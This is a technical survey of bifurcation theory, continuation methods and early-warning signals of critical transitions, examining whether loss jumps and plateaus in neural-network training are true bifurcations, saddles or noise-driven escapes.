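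This dispute is partly about what counts as a bifurcation. Parker and Dimitrov classify the ways a symmetric solution can split. Agmon also includes changes in which of two separate solutions is best, but considers such jumps rare in practice.

The distinction between supercritical and subcritical pitchforks matters more for forecasting. Parker and Dimitrov found a subcritical one at β ≈ 1.0387 in a problem closely related to the bottleneck, using data with four clumps. They also found a fold at β ≈ 1.0375, so other solutions existed before the old one lost stability. Parker and Dimitrov note that identical groups can in theory divide in any proportion, but researchers have only seen one group separate from the rest at a time in optimisation runs. It is still unknown whether the sequence of splits ends at the best possible grouping.

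### What following a branch costs

An exact predictor step solves a system with one linear equation per weight, and the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries and solving the system once takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Training such a network on 20 billion tokens takes roughly 10²⁰ operations, so a single predictor step would take as much computation as nearly three million training runs.

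*The Information Bottleneck EM Algorithm* (Elidan and Friedman, 2003) used continuation to fit statistical models with hidden variables, after raising the control parameter in fixed steps had failed. The full matrix required too much computation even for small datasets, so Elidan and Friedman kept only its diagonal and the column for the control parameter. With this approximation, the amount of computation was proportional to the number of unknowns. For neural networks, a program can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix, using about as much computation as a few gradient calculations. But solvers that use such products need more of them as an eigenvalue approaches zero, so the amount of computation rises near a split.

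The relevant eigenvalue is also hard to recognise. Parker and Dimitrov show that the bottleneck's Hessian has zero eigenvalues at every β, so a program has to look for an additional zero eigenvalue. Many networks pose the same problem, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, and each such unit adds a zero eigenvalue at any solution. Following every branch is also infeasible, since thirty successive two-way splits would lead to about a billion endpoints.

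Continuation work from 2025 is still small in scale. Alpay (2025), in *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories*, tracks a modified bottleneck objective. To prevent abrupt splits, the method increases the randomness of the code whenever the smallest Hessian eigenvalue nears zero. The tests used problems with at most eight values per variable. *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods* (2025) applies pseudo-arclength continuation to neural networks and reports better generalisation on four of five tasks. It leaves standard image classifiers such as ResNet to future work.

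### Why ordinary training leaves the path

Continuation keeps the solution at a root of H for every value of s. Ordinary training usually keeps the loss function fixed and moves the weights downhill from a random start, so the slope reaches zero only at the end of the run, if at all. A negative Hessian eigenvalue during the run does not mean that a solution has lost stability, because the weights are not at a solution.

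Suppose, though, that some quantity in training did play the part of s. The weights would still have to settle faster than s changed, and near a split they cannot, because the pull back towards the old solution fades to nothing. Take the example with a = 0, start the weight at 0.001, and raise s from 0 to 1 at a constant rate r while the weight moves downhill. As long as w is small, it changes at the rate (2s − 1)w, which gives

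w = 0.001·exp((s² − s)/r).

The weight shrinks until s = 1/2 and then grows, but it only gets back to 0.001 at s = 1. Without noise, this happens however slowly s rises. The weight is still close to the solution at 0 at the end, even though that solution became unstable halfway through. Random noise shortens the delay by keeping the weight from shrinking so close to 0. When the weight leaves the old solution then depends on the noise, how fast s changes, and where that solution lost its stability.

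## Which transitions give warning, and which do not?

As a solution nears its crossing, the pull back towards it weakens, so random disturbances last longer. This effect is called critical slowing down. In a noisy system, an observer can sometimes detect it without knowing the equations, and most methods for predicting sudden changes in climate and ecology rely on detecting it.

### Critical slowing down

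Suppose a quantity x returns to its resting value at rate k while noise of size s disturbs it. In each short interval dt, the pull shrinks x by a fraction k·dt and the noise adds a random amount with variance s²·dt. The variance V of x therefore obeys

dV/dt = s² − 2kV,

and settles where the two terms cancel, at V = s²/(2k). A displacement shrinks on average by a factor exp(−k) per time step, so measurements one step apart have a correlation of exp(−k), the lag-one autocorrelation. Both numbers rise as k falls. For s = 0.1:

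| Pull k | Recovery time 1/k | Variance | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The estimates become less accurate as k falls, which is when they matter most. A record of 1,000 steps gives the variance to within about 7 per cent at k = 0.5, but only to within about 45 per cent at k = 0.01, because neighbouring measurements are then nearly identical.

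How early the variance rises depends on the type of bifurcation. For the earlier loss w⁴/4 − a·w²/2, which has a pitchfork at a = 0, the pull towards w = 0 shrinks in proportion to d, the distance left to the bifurcation. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) gives the pull near a fold as 2√d. The variance therefore doubles halfway to a pitchfork, but not until three quarters of the way to a fold.

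### Abrupt changes can give warning

Abrupt transitions can give warning, although a common claim is that only gradual ones do. Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, trace this claim to equilibrium physics, where a system always occupies its lowest state. If there are two wells, the system switches as soon as the other one becomes lower, and neither well has to flatten first. But a real system can stay in the higher well, as a metastable state, until that well disappears at a fold, which physicists call a spinodal point. The well flattens before it disappears, so slowing down can precede the abrupt change.

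Both cases occur in the loss

L(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2 − h·w.

At h = 0 the two wells are equally deep and each has curvature 2. As h rises past 0, the right-hand well becomes the lower one, but neither well's curvature changes suddenly. Without noise, a weight in the left-hand well stays there until h reaches about 0.385, where the well vanishes. The left-hand well's curvature falls from 2 at h = 0 to 1.32 at h = 0.2 and 0.19 at h = 0.38, so the variance rises about tenfold, mostly as h nears 0.385.

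Noise can push the weight out of the left-hand well much earlier. As h rises from 0 to 0.2, the barrier that keeps it there falls from 0.25 to 0.08. With noise of size 0.2, the standard formula for escape times gives an average wait of about a million units of time at h = 0 and a few hundred at h = 0.2, while the variance rises by only about half. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) therefore separates slower recovery from easier escape, and recommends deciding which kind of change to anticipate before choosing what to measure.

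### Changes driven by noise or by speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes changes caused by a bifurcation, by noise, and by the speed at which a control parameter moves. In a purely noise-driven change, the control parameter can stay fixed while a rare run of disturbances in the same direction carries the system over the barrier between two stable basins. The average waiting time may be calculable, but the system does not recover from disturbances more slowly before a jump, so there is no slowing down to warn of a particular one.

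Variance and autocorrelation, the usual warning signals, can fall even as a transition becomes more likely. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes this in basins that become narrower and steeper as a parameter changes, where the transition is a random jump out of the basin.

Ashwin and colleagues illustrate the effect of speed with

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

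where the control parameter λ rises at a steady rate r. For any fixed λ there is a stable state at x = −λ − √μ, and the pull towards it is always 2√μ. However, the stable state keeps moving, and x has to keep up. Writing y = x + λ gives

dy/dt = y² − μ + r,

which has a stable resting point only if r is less than μ. With μ = 1, the system follows the stable state at r = 0.9 and loses it at r = 1.1. Continuation would find no bifurcation here, because it lets the system settle at each value of λ.

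Changes of this kind can sometimes give warning too, as Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) note in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*. In the example, this would happen if r rose slowly towards μ, because the equation for y would then approach a fold.

Slowing down can also occur without a crossing. In the earlier tilted loss, w⁴/4 − a·w²/2 − 0.01·w, the pull toward the lowest point falls from 1 to about 0.11 as a rises from −1, and then recovers. The variance would rise about ninefold, even though the lowest point never loses stability.

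### The delay after a crossing

Even a correct warning of a crossing can be a poor forecast of the visible change. Suppose the growth rate of a disturbance is zero at the crossing and then rises as r·t, where t counts steps. A small disturbance x obeys dx/dt = r·t·x, so

x = x₀·exp(r·t²/2).

It has grown a thousandfold after √(2 ln 1000 / r) steps, which is about 370 steps for r = 0.0001 and 3,700 for r = 0.000001. By then the control parameter has moved by 0.037 in the faster run and 0.0037 in the slower one. So when the control parameter changes more slowly, the visible change takes more steps to appear, but it appears at a parameter value closer to the crossing.

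The starting size x₀ comes from the noise. *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise* (Berglund and Gentz, 2000) proves that when a parameter passes slowly through a symmetric pitchfork under weak noise, the paths are spread over a width of about s/r^(1/4) around the crossing. With high probability, they begin to leave the old solution about 1/√r steps later, and the end of this departure window depends on the noise only through the square root of its logarithm. For example, at r = 0.0001, a disturbance takes about 370 steps to grow a thousandfold. If it starts a thousand times smaller, it must grow a millionfold, which takes about 530 steps. Someone who knows r and the rough size of the noise can therefore correct for most of the delay.

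Warning signs of a transition can't predict its direction in the same way. Berglund and Gentz found that each branch has a probability close to one half, wherever the path started. According to *Stochastic calculus*, a path is unlikely to cross back once it is on a branch. In this system, forks of a path made at the crossing would therefore split about evenly between the branches, while forks made after the paths separate would nearly all end up on the same branch.

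At a fold the old solution disappears, so the system leaves it without a disturbance having to grow first. *Stochastic calculus* gives a delay proportional to r^(2/3) on the control-parameter axis, or r^(−1/3) in steps. Moving the parameter a hundred times more slowly therefore multiplies the delay in steps by about 4.6 at a fold, compared with ten in the pitchfork calculation.

### Successes and the cases that researchers chose

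Researchers in other fields have looked for these signals in real data for about twenty years. Dakos and colleagues reviewed this work and found that most case studies reported detecting them. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes one of the best experiments, in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased predation by fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the food web approached its shift. The same review reports that sediments from another lake recorded "flickering", in which the water alternated between clear and turbid for years before it stayed turbid.

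A high success rate in published cases is weak evidence, however, because researchers often choose systems that they already know have tipped. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) tested how much this matters by simulating populations that normally stay near a healthy size but die out if they fall below a threshold. The birth and death rates never changed, so no bifurcation was approaching. They selected 266 populations that had collapsed by chance and looked for warnings just before each collapse.

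Many of these collapsed populations showed stronger upward trends in variance or autocorrelation than otherwise identical populations that had survived. A population that crosses the threshold by chance must do so through a quick run of losses, because the pull toward its stable state would otherwise bring it back. That run raises both statistics if it fills enough of the measurement window. The run is the start of the collapse itself, and while it is happening the population is still more likely to recover than to collapse. A method that fitted an explicit model of an approaching fold gave no false detections in the 266 cases, although Boettiger and Hastings did not consider it immune to the same bias.

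Their remedy was to run repeated experiments and keep every outcome. This is hard with a lake or a climate but much easier with a neural network, because researchers can repeat a training run with new seeds and include the runs in which no transition occurred.

### Tests that included systems without a transition

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, included such controls. They studied plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. For each method, they chose the data cleaning that gave it the best chance on the lakes with transitions. The best group of methods, which combined several species, classified 59 per cent of cases correctly in monthly data and 71 per cent in yearly data, but neither result was clearly better than guessing. The classic approach,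 which uses a moving window to look for a trend in one series, was right only 29 per cent of the time in yearly data.

A study of honey bees had a clearer outcome. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five mite-infested colonies that collapsed with five treated colonies that survived. Three mathematical models of a colony contained a transcritical bifurcation, so theory predicted slowing down. The researchers scored each signal by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen colony that collapsed gets a higher warning score than one that survived, which is 0.5 for guessing. In daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. With measurements every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38.

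The average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66, although ten colonies are too few for a reliable ranking. Simulations by Proverbio and colleagues suggest one reason for the poor results. They found no lasting significant warning in a simulated year at any sampling rate, and in a much longer simulation the signals became significant only after about 1,600 days. The temperature noise in the real hives was also strongly correlated over time, whereas the formula exp(−k) assumes that each disturbance is independent of the last.

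Early warning signals appear to miss epileptic seizures, judging by the title of *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019). They can also give false alarms. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show the usual signals but have no critical transition.

### Detectors that learn from examples

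Machine learning can combine many weak signals, and simulated transitions provide plenty of training data. But the resulting detector is hard to use on systems unlike those it learned from. O'Brien and colleagues tested EWSNet, a learned detector, on lakes without adapting it to them. One version caught 92 per cent of transitions in monthly data but gave a false alarm in 80 per cent of the series that had no transition. A version trained on rescaled data gave far fewer false alarms but caught only 12 per cent of transitions.

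Dylewsky (2022), in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, trained detectors only on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. The detectors worked well on simulations of vegetation and sea ice, with best AUCs of 0.94 and 0.97. On abrupt shifts in four large climate models, AUC ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5. Some of those shifts may not have been caused by bifurcations, and so would have lacked the signal the detectors were trained to find.

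Transfer can also work in only one direction. Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, trained detectors on each of three simulated systems and tested them on all three. Detectors were nearly perfect on their own system but sometimes no better than random on another. A detector trained on a vegetation model worked much better on a standard physics model than one trained on the physics model worked on vegetation. They suggest that the same warning signal was stronger in the physics model, so a detector trained there was poorly tuned to the weaker signal in the vegetation model.

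Examples from the system being monitored seem to help most. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) introduces TipPFN, a transformer trained on simulated bifurcations that can also take in complete example runs from a new system. Across fifteen datasets, its average AUC was 0.66 with no examples and 0.84 with two, compared with 0.57 for a rising trend in variance. On four systems with rate-driven changes, variance scored 0.27 to 0.48, while TipPFN with two examples scored 0.67 to 0.91. Part of TipPFN's advantage came from extra measurements that carried information about the control parameter. Every method performed close to chance on recordings from before epileptic seizures.

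### Conditions that training may violate

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation assume that the system fluctuates around a solution. If the weights are still moving downhill, a window of measurements mixes that movement with the noise, and both statistics can rise even if no solution is losing stability.

As with continuation, the landscape also has to change slowly compared with the recovery time. This is impossible close to a crossing, and Ashwin and colleagues point out that there is no general reason to expect it elsewhere. If a pitchfork is t steps away and the pull weakens by r per step, recovery takes 1/(r·t) steps. This is longer than the time left once t is below 1/√r, which is 100 steps for r = 0.0001. The variance then stops following s²/(2k), so it stays finite at the crossing, where the formula gives infinity. A sudden change of training data or step size could leave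 no slow approach to measure.

Changes in the noise can produce a false warning. Each training step estimates the slope from a batch of examples, and halving the batch size roughly doubles the variance of the error in that estimate. The variance of the weights around a solution would then double with no change in stability. Autocorrelation is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the size of the noise, but it can rise even when stability hasn't changed if successive disturbances become correlated.

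Finally, the measured quantity has to include the direction in which the landscape is softening. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analysed a measurement that mixes this direction with a stable one. Near a fold, its variance is

A/(4√d) + B,

where A depends on how strongly the measurement picks up the softening direction and B is the constant contribution of the stable one. Suppose an alarm goes off when the total variance has risen by 50 per cent. If all the initial variance comes from the softening direction, the alarm comes 56 per cent of the way to the fold. If a tenth of it does, the alarm comes after 97 per cent, and if a hundredth does, after 99.96 per cent. A network has so many directions that a single loss curve could easily be in the last of these situations.

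Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also considered systems with inertia, in which the position keeps moving after a push. The variance of the position grows without limit near the fold, but the variance of the velocity stays constant. Many training methods give the weights similar momentum, so the size of the weight updates could look steady while the weights wander further from the solution.

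## Does ordinary training pass through the same kinds of splits?

Annealing and continuation both change a control parameter slowly enough for the solution to adjust to each change. In ordinary training, four quantities could serve as the control parameter. The experimenter sets the weight decay and the amount of data, and usually keeps both fixed during a run. The noise in the gradient depends partly on the training settings and partly on how well the network already fits its examples. The size of the weights changes because the network learns.

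### Weight decay

Weight decay amounts to adding a penalty β·w² to the loss for every weight w. In the one-weight example, adding the penalty to (1 − w²)²/4 gives, up to a constant,

w⁴/4 − (1 − 2β)·w²/2.

This is the earlier family of losses with a = 1 − 2β. The solution at w = 0 is stable when β is above 1/2 and splits in a pitchfork bifurcation when β falls below 1/2.

If the network multiplies its input by w three times instead of twice, the loss becomes (1 − w³)²/4 + β·w², and the solution at w = 0 is now stable for every positive β. As β rises from zero, the useful solution moves inwards from w = 1. Above β ≈ 0.298, it has a higher loss than the solution at w = 0, but it remains metastable until it disappears in a fold at β ≈ 0.354, when w is still 0.63.

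Ersoy and colleagues report the same contrast in real networks, where raising the penalty produces continuous transitions with one hidden layer and jumps with more. The digit classifier in which they found five transitions had two hidden layers of 128 units. They explain the jumps through curvature. The penalty adds the same positive amount to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so a solution can be stable even where the error alone curves downwards, until that curvature outweighs the penalty. They tracked the fifty largest eigenvalues of the error's Hessian near the fourth transition, and the fiftieth fell below zero as the network approached it.

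They also note that the jump typically comes at a β above the value where the two solutions have equal loss, and that the delay depends on the learning rate, the algorithm and the starting point. A metastable state would produce such a delay.

These results are good evidence that trained networks have splits of the kind the theory describes. But an ordinary training run keeps β fixed, and Ersoy and colleagues leave open how its path relates to the one they traced.

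### Noise in the gradient

The closest thing to a temperature in ordinary training is the randomness from estimating the gradient on small batches. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) gives the usual estimate, that temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Halving the learning rate would then cool the network as much as doubling the batch size. Many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, which is a kind of annealing.

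*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) goes further and proposes that training at a fixed learning rate minimises

F = U − T·S,

where U is the expected training loss, S is the entropy of the distribution of weights, and T rises with the learning rate. This has the same form as the free energy in deterministic annealing. However, the entropy there came from the cluster assignments, while here it measures how widely the weights themselves wander, so the formula 2·λ_max does not carry over.

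The learning rate also only partly controls this temperature. If a network fits every training example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise vanishes at any learning rate. The simple ratio can also fail in other ways. Earlier work that assigned each layer its own temperature found that these temperatures depended on the settings in a more complicated way.

### Growing weights

*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) directly computes the bifurcations in a learning network of 81 neurons that all connect to one another. A Hopfield network stores a memory as a resting state, and activity that starts near a stored pattern settles into the matching state. The researchers repeatedly presented six random patterns, each for 12 units of time, while a Hebbian rule strengthened connections between neurons that were active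 together. They then froze the weights at successive moments of training, removed the input, and computed the resting states and their stability, using training time t as the control parameter.

At first the only resting state had zero activity everywhere. It lost stability in a pitchfork bifurcation at t = 6.5, which created two new stable states. Fold bifurcations added two more at t ≈ 22.9 and another four at t ≈ 35.9.

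A rough calculation gives the time of the pitchfork. Activity near zero decays at rate 1, while the connections amplify it. During the first pattern each connection grows by about 1/300 per unit of time, and every neuron has 80 of them. The model multiplies the total by a gain of 0.3 and by the slope of its activation function, 1.4, once for the activities and once for the weights. The amplification is therefore about

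0.3 × 1.4² × 80 × t/300 ≈ 0.157·t,

which overtakes the decay at t ≈ 6.4.

Folds also destroyed memories. At t ≈ 509, two stable states each merged with a saddle and vanished, after their largest eigenvalues had approached zero. By t = 2,000 the network no longer had a separate memory of the fifth pattern. In a three-neuron version, the weights crossed the pitchfork bifurcation at t ≈ 48, crossed back at t ≈ 52, and crossed again at t ≈ 79. Because a crossing can reverse, it does not by itself mean the network has committed to a solution.

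The calculation works because the activity settles about 300 times faster than the weights change, so the weights act as a slowly changing control parameter for the activity. Essex and colleagues point out that the complete system, with the weights counted as part of its state, has fixed parameters and therefore no bifurcations. The image classifiers and transformers discussed so far have no activity that must settle. Their growing weights can act as a control parameter only if some other part of the network adjusts much faster than the rest.

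### Amount of data

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory treats the number of training examples, n, as the control parameter. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weight settings instead of choosing one. Each setting w gets a probability proportional to exp(−n·L(w)) times its prior probability, where L is the average loss. The corresponding factor in deterministic annealing was exp(−distance/T), so n takes the place of 1/T, and adding data corresponds to lowering the temperature.

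The probability that collects around a solution depends on its loss and on the volume of nearby weights with similar loss. The volume with loss within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A low LLC means that many nearby settings do almost equally well. For the loss w², the nearby weights fill an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example a²b², which has two weights but λ = 1/2 instead of 1, because either weight can vary freely when the other is zero.

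An excess loss below about 1/n hardly reduces a setting's probability, so the volume that counts is roughly n^(−λ). The total probability around a solution is then about exp(−n·L)·n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n.

With few examples the second term matters more, and the learner favours a simple solution even if its loss is higher. The first term grows faster, so a more complex solution with lower loss eventually wins. If the gaps between the two solutions are Δλ and ΔL, the change comes when

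n / log n = Δλ / ΔL.

For an LLC gap of 100 and a loss gap of 0.05, the right-hand side is 2,000 and n is about 19,800. Doubling the loss gap reduces n to about 9,100. The change is sharp, since in the first case 1 per cent more data makes the complex solution about 7,000 times as probable as the simple one.

Here the two solutions swap rank, as when the deeper of two wells becomes the shallower. Neither solution has to lose stability, so this is not a crossing. A network trained by gradient descent could stay in the simple solution long after the complex one ranks higher under the formula, and slowing down would give no warning of the critical n.

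### Checking the formula in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Only one input is active at a time. Each input has an arrow in the plane, and in the important solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon solution represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while the hexagon solution represents all six.

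The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.06874, and the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The LLC rises by 1.5 because the sixth arrow fixes three more parameters, its two coordinates and a bias, and each adds a half. The short formula predicts the change from pentagon to hexagon at n/log n = 73, or about 445 examples. Including the constant terms it omits raises the prediction by about a third, to about 600. Samples from the Bayesian distribution changed from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons at about that size.

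The same network trained by gradient descent also paused at plateaus that matched polygons, and the estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped. Chen and colleagues proposed that a Bayesian transition underlies every such jump (the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis). They saw no jump that lowered both the loss and the LLC, which would have counted against the hypothesis because a Bayesian learner would already have preferred the new solution with less data.

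This supports the order of the stages but not their timing. The critical n is a number of examples, and n stays the same throughout a run on a fixed dataset. The formula can predict that runs with 300 and 3,000 examples should favour different solutions, but it has no variable for training steps, so it cannot predict when either run will change.

### From the Bayesian learner to gradient descent

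No theorem yet links the formula to ordinary gradient descent. A link exists for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a modified algorithm that adds independent random noise to every update. According to *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026), the weights in such an algorithm eventually follow the Bayesian distribution. In ordinary training, the noise comes from the choice of examples instead. A run may also stop long before it has visited the competing solutions in the right proportions.

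*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) comes closer to describing the motion itself. Larsson studies where added noise carries weights that already have zero loss when the learning rate is very small. Take the loss x⁴·y², which is zero whenever x or y is zero. The LLC is 1/2 along the line y = 0 and 1/4 along the line x = 0. A heuristic calculation shows that weights starting on the line y = 0 drift towards the line x = 0 with a pull of about 2/x, which grows as they approach. Once they reach the line x = 0, they stay on it.

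Larsson derives a candidate description of this drift for a broad class of loss functions, but does not prove that the actual process converges to it. The result also assumes noise of equal strength in all directions. Even a complete proof would cover only part of the free-energy formula, because the drift is between equally good solutions, from higher to lower LLC. The jumps in the toy model, by contrast, went to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC.

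Another problem is that the LLC measures how the volume of nearby, almost equally good weights shrinks around a local minimum, but a plateau in training often lies near a saddle. Some nearby weights then have lower loss than the saddle, so the volume does not shrink to zero. Levine lists finding the right replacement definition as an open problem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to agents that learn from rewards, and likewise calls the formula's link to the stages of gradient descent conjectural.

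### Four strategies and two thresholds

Data variety can also act as a control parameter. Gibson and colleagues varied K, the number of Markov chains in the training data. They identified which of their four strategies the transformer was using at each point by comparing its predictions with those of four ideal predictors and measuring its attention patterns.

Every network began by counting single states in the current sequence. When K was below about 94, it then moved to stored tables, first matching chains by single states and gradually changing to pairs. When K was above 94, it jumped to counting pairs. It would eventually switch to stored tables if K was below a second threshold of about 7,000, but should keep counting pairs indefinitely if K was higher. The second threshold is extrapolated from how the wait for the switch lengthened as K rose. Another estimate, based on the share of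 chains the network memorised, is about 5,000.

The two thresholds have different causes. The upper one reflects capacity: the network has to store every chain's table, and in a simplified model, removing a layer from the part that decodes the tables cut the threshold tenfold. The lower one comes from a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture,

p = θ·p_a + (1 − θ)·p_b,

where a and b are two internal circuits and θ is the share given to the first. Training raises θ if circuit a currently predicts better. Circuit a's gradient is proportional to θ and circuit b's to 1 − θ, so the leading circuit also learns faster. If θ adjusts quickly compared with the circuits, a small early lead can decide the outcome even if the other circuit would have been better in the end.

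The researchers tested this by slowing the learning of the attention that the pair-counting circuit needs. They changed only the gradients, not the network's computation or loss function. The lower threshold roughly doubled even though the losses and LLCs of the competing solutions had not changed, which is strong evidence that free energy alone doesn't explain the threshold. In a second test, they gave the network the identity of the chain it was seeing, and the threshold rose tenfold. This result is also consistent with a race, but the added information changes the problem the network has to solve.

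The researchers trained 64 networks at K = 94 on the same chains with different seeds. Some formed the pair-counting circuit early, others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. K alone therefore predicts a network's strategy far from the threshold, but not near it.

### Plateaus and jumps at fixed settings

A staircase-shaped loss curve can appear without any control parameter reaching a critical value. Levine describes the standard example, a network that multiplies several matrices together with no other operations. With two matrices and suitable starting weights, it learns each independent pattern in the data according to

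da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where s is the pattern's strength, a is how much of it the network has learned, and the unit of time is chosen for convenience. Starting from a = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned after 3.5 units of time and one of strength 0.5 after 6.2. Starting from a millionth, the times are 6.9 and 13.1. The loss drops once for each pattern, with plateaus between the drops, yet the data, the loss function and the learning rate never change. The plateaus are near saddles, which were unstable from the start.

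The jump to pair counting is similar. Gibson and colleagues reduced that part of the transformer to two main quantities, which measure how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state and how strongly the second layer uses that information. Both are zero at the plateau, which is approximately a saddle, but slight regularities in the sequences tilt it towards the useful solution. Both quantities therefore grow steadily from the start, and the loss drops when they become large enough. When the researchers removed the regularity that drives the first quantity, that quantity grew with the square of time rather than linearly, as their theory predicted.

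A jump in a measured quantity is even weaker evidence of a bifurcation. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Early in training, the length of its words and the number it spelled correctly changed abruptly, although the loss curves showed no clear transition. They call this a phase transition, but only training time varied. Training time worked as a control parameter in the Hopfield network because the researchers could freeze the weights and let the activity settle, but this model has no activity that would settle if its weights were frozen.

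### Measurements that tell them apart

The escape direction is the direction in which the weights leave the plateau. The measurements below distinguish between a saddle, a crossing, and a random jump out of a metastable state.

| Measurement | Saddle | Crossing | Random jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature along the escape direction | Negative throughout the plateau | Positive, then passes through zero | Positive until the jump |
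| Effect of a small push in that direction | Grows | Shrinks before the crossing, grows after it | Shrinks |
| Holding the control parameter fixed early in the plateau | The jump still comes | No jump | The jump still comes, after a random wait |

The third measurement is easiest for settings such as the learning rate or weight decay. If the experimenter stops a planned change to one of these settings early in the plateau and copies of the run still jump at the expected time, that change did not cause the jump. This test can't rule out a control parameter inside the network, such as the size of the weights, because it can keep changing as the network learns. The experimenter would have to hold that quantity fixed as well, for example by rescaling the weights after every step.

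In the one-weight example with fixed loss, the weight grew by about 10 per cent per step near the saddle. A push that doubles the weight at any point while it is still small should therefore shorten the plateau by about seven steps. Before a crossing, the same push would fade, and an early one would make almost no difference.

The smallest eigenvalue of the whole Hessian is a poor substitute for the curvature along the escape direction, because a large network can have negative eigenvalues throughout training that are unrelated to the coming jump. After the run, a researcher can take the change in the weights at the start of the jump and measure the curvature along that direction at earlier checkpoints. The slope along that direction also matters, because a steady slope, like the one in the pair-counting transformer, can move the weights off a plateau whatever the sign of the curvature.

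## Can internal measurements show a split before behaviour changes?

The curvature along the escape direction can distinguish a saddle from a crossing, but researchers know that direction only after the network has jumped. A warning during the run therefore requires a different measurement. Two candidates are the losses on individual examples and the hidden states (the numbers a layer computes for each input).

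### Annealing inside a training run

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) applies the clustering formula from deterministic annealing to a network's hidden states. While the network trains, a small clustering model called a probe fits ten centres to these states. The probe is a Gaussian mixture, which places a bell-shaped cloud around each centre. All the clouds have the same width, set by the precision β, which is one over a cloud's variance in any direction. The probe adjusts its centres and β to make the observed hidden states as probable as possible. It sends no gradient back to the network, so it does not affect training.

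As far as it depends on the centres, the probe's loss is the free energy F from deterministic annealing divided by the temperature T, with β = 2/T. The earlier derivation therefore carries over: as β rises, the arrangement with all centres at the mean first loses stability along the direction in which the hidden states vary most. Rose's critical temperature, 2·λ_max, becomes a critical precision of

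β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the hidden states' covariance matrix. On artificial data with two groups, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian reached zero at this precision to four decimal places. As β rose, the centres visibly separated only about 30 per cent above it, because a tiny displacement needs time to grow. When β fell again, they merged within 4 per cent of it.

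In annealing the data stay fixed, but here both β and β_c can change. Fitting the probe usually raises β, while β_c falls if the network spreads its hidden states further apart. Yang tracks the ratio β/β_c, and a crossing occurs when it passes 1. This must happen if β starts below β_c and later stays above it.

A crossing is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is almost inevitable when β starts low. The user chooses the starting value, and Yang deliberately sets it low. While the centres are together, the best-fitting precision is one over the average variance, whereas β_c is one over the largest variance. For hidden states with variances of 4, 1 and 1 in three directions, the best fit is 1/2 and the critical value is 1/4. The ratio therefore tends to end up above 1 whether or not the hidden states form separate groups, unless they spread equally in every direction.

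The crossing is also a property of the probe. The derivation does not show that the network's weights are at a solution that loses stability when the crossing occurs.

### Four trajectory shapes

Yang plots the ratio against NC1, which measures how widely the hidden states spread within each class compared with the distance between classes. NC1 falls as the classes separate. Unlike the ratio, it can only be computed with class labels.

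| Shape | What happens | Where Yang observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Full V | The ratio rises past 1 while NC1 climbs to a peak and then falls | A sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's hidden states |
| Fold-back | β_c starts rising faster than β, so the ratio falls while NC1 keeps falling | Two methods of learning from unlabelled images, DINO and SimCLR |
| Delayed escape | The ratio passes 1 early, but NC1 stays high for thousands of steps before dropping | Grokking |
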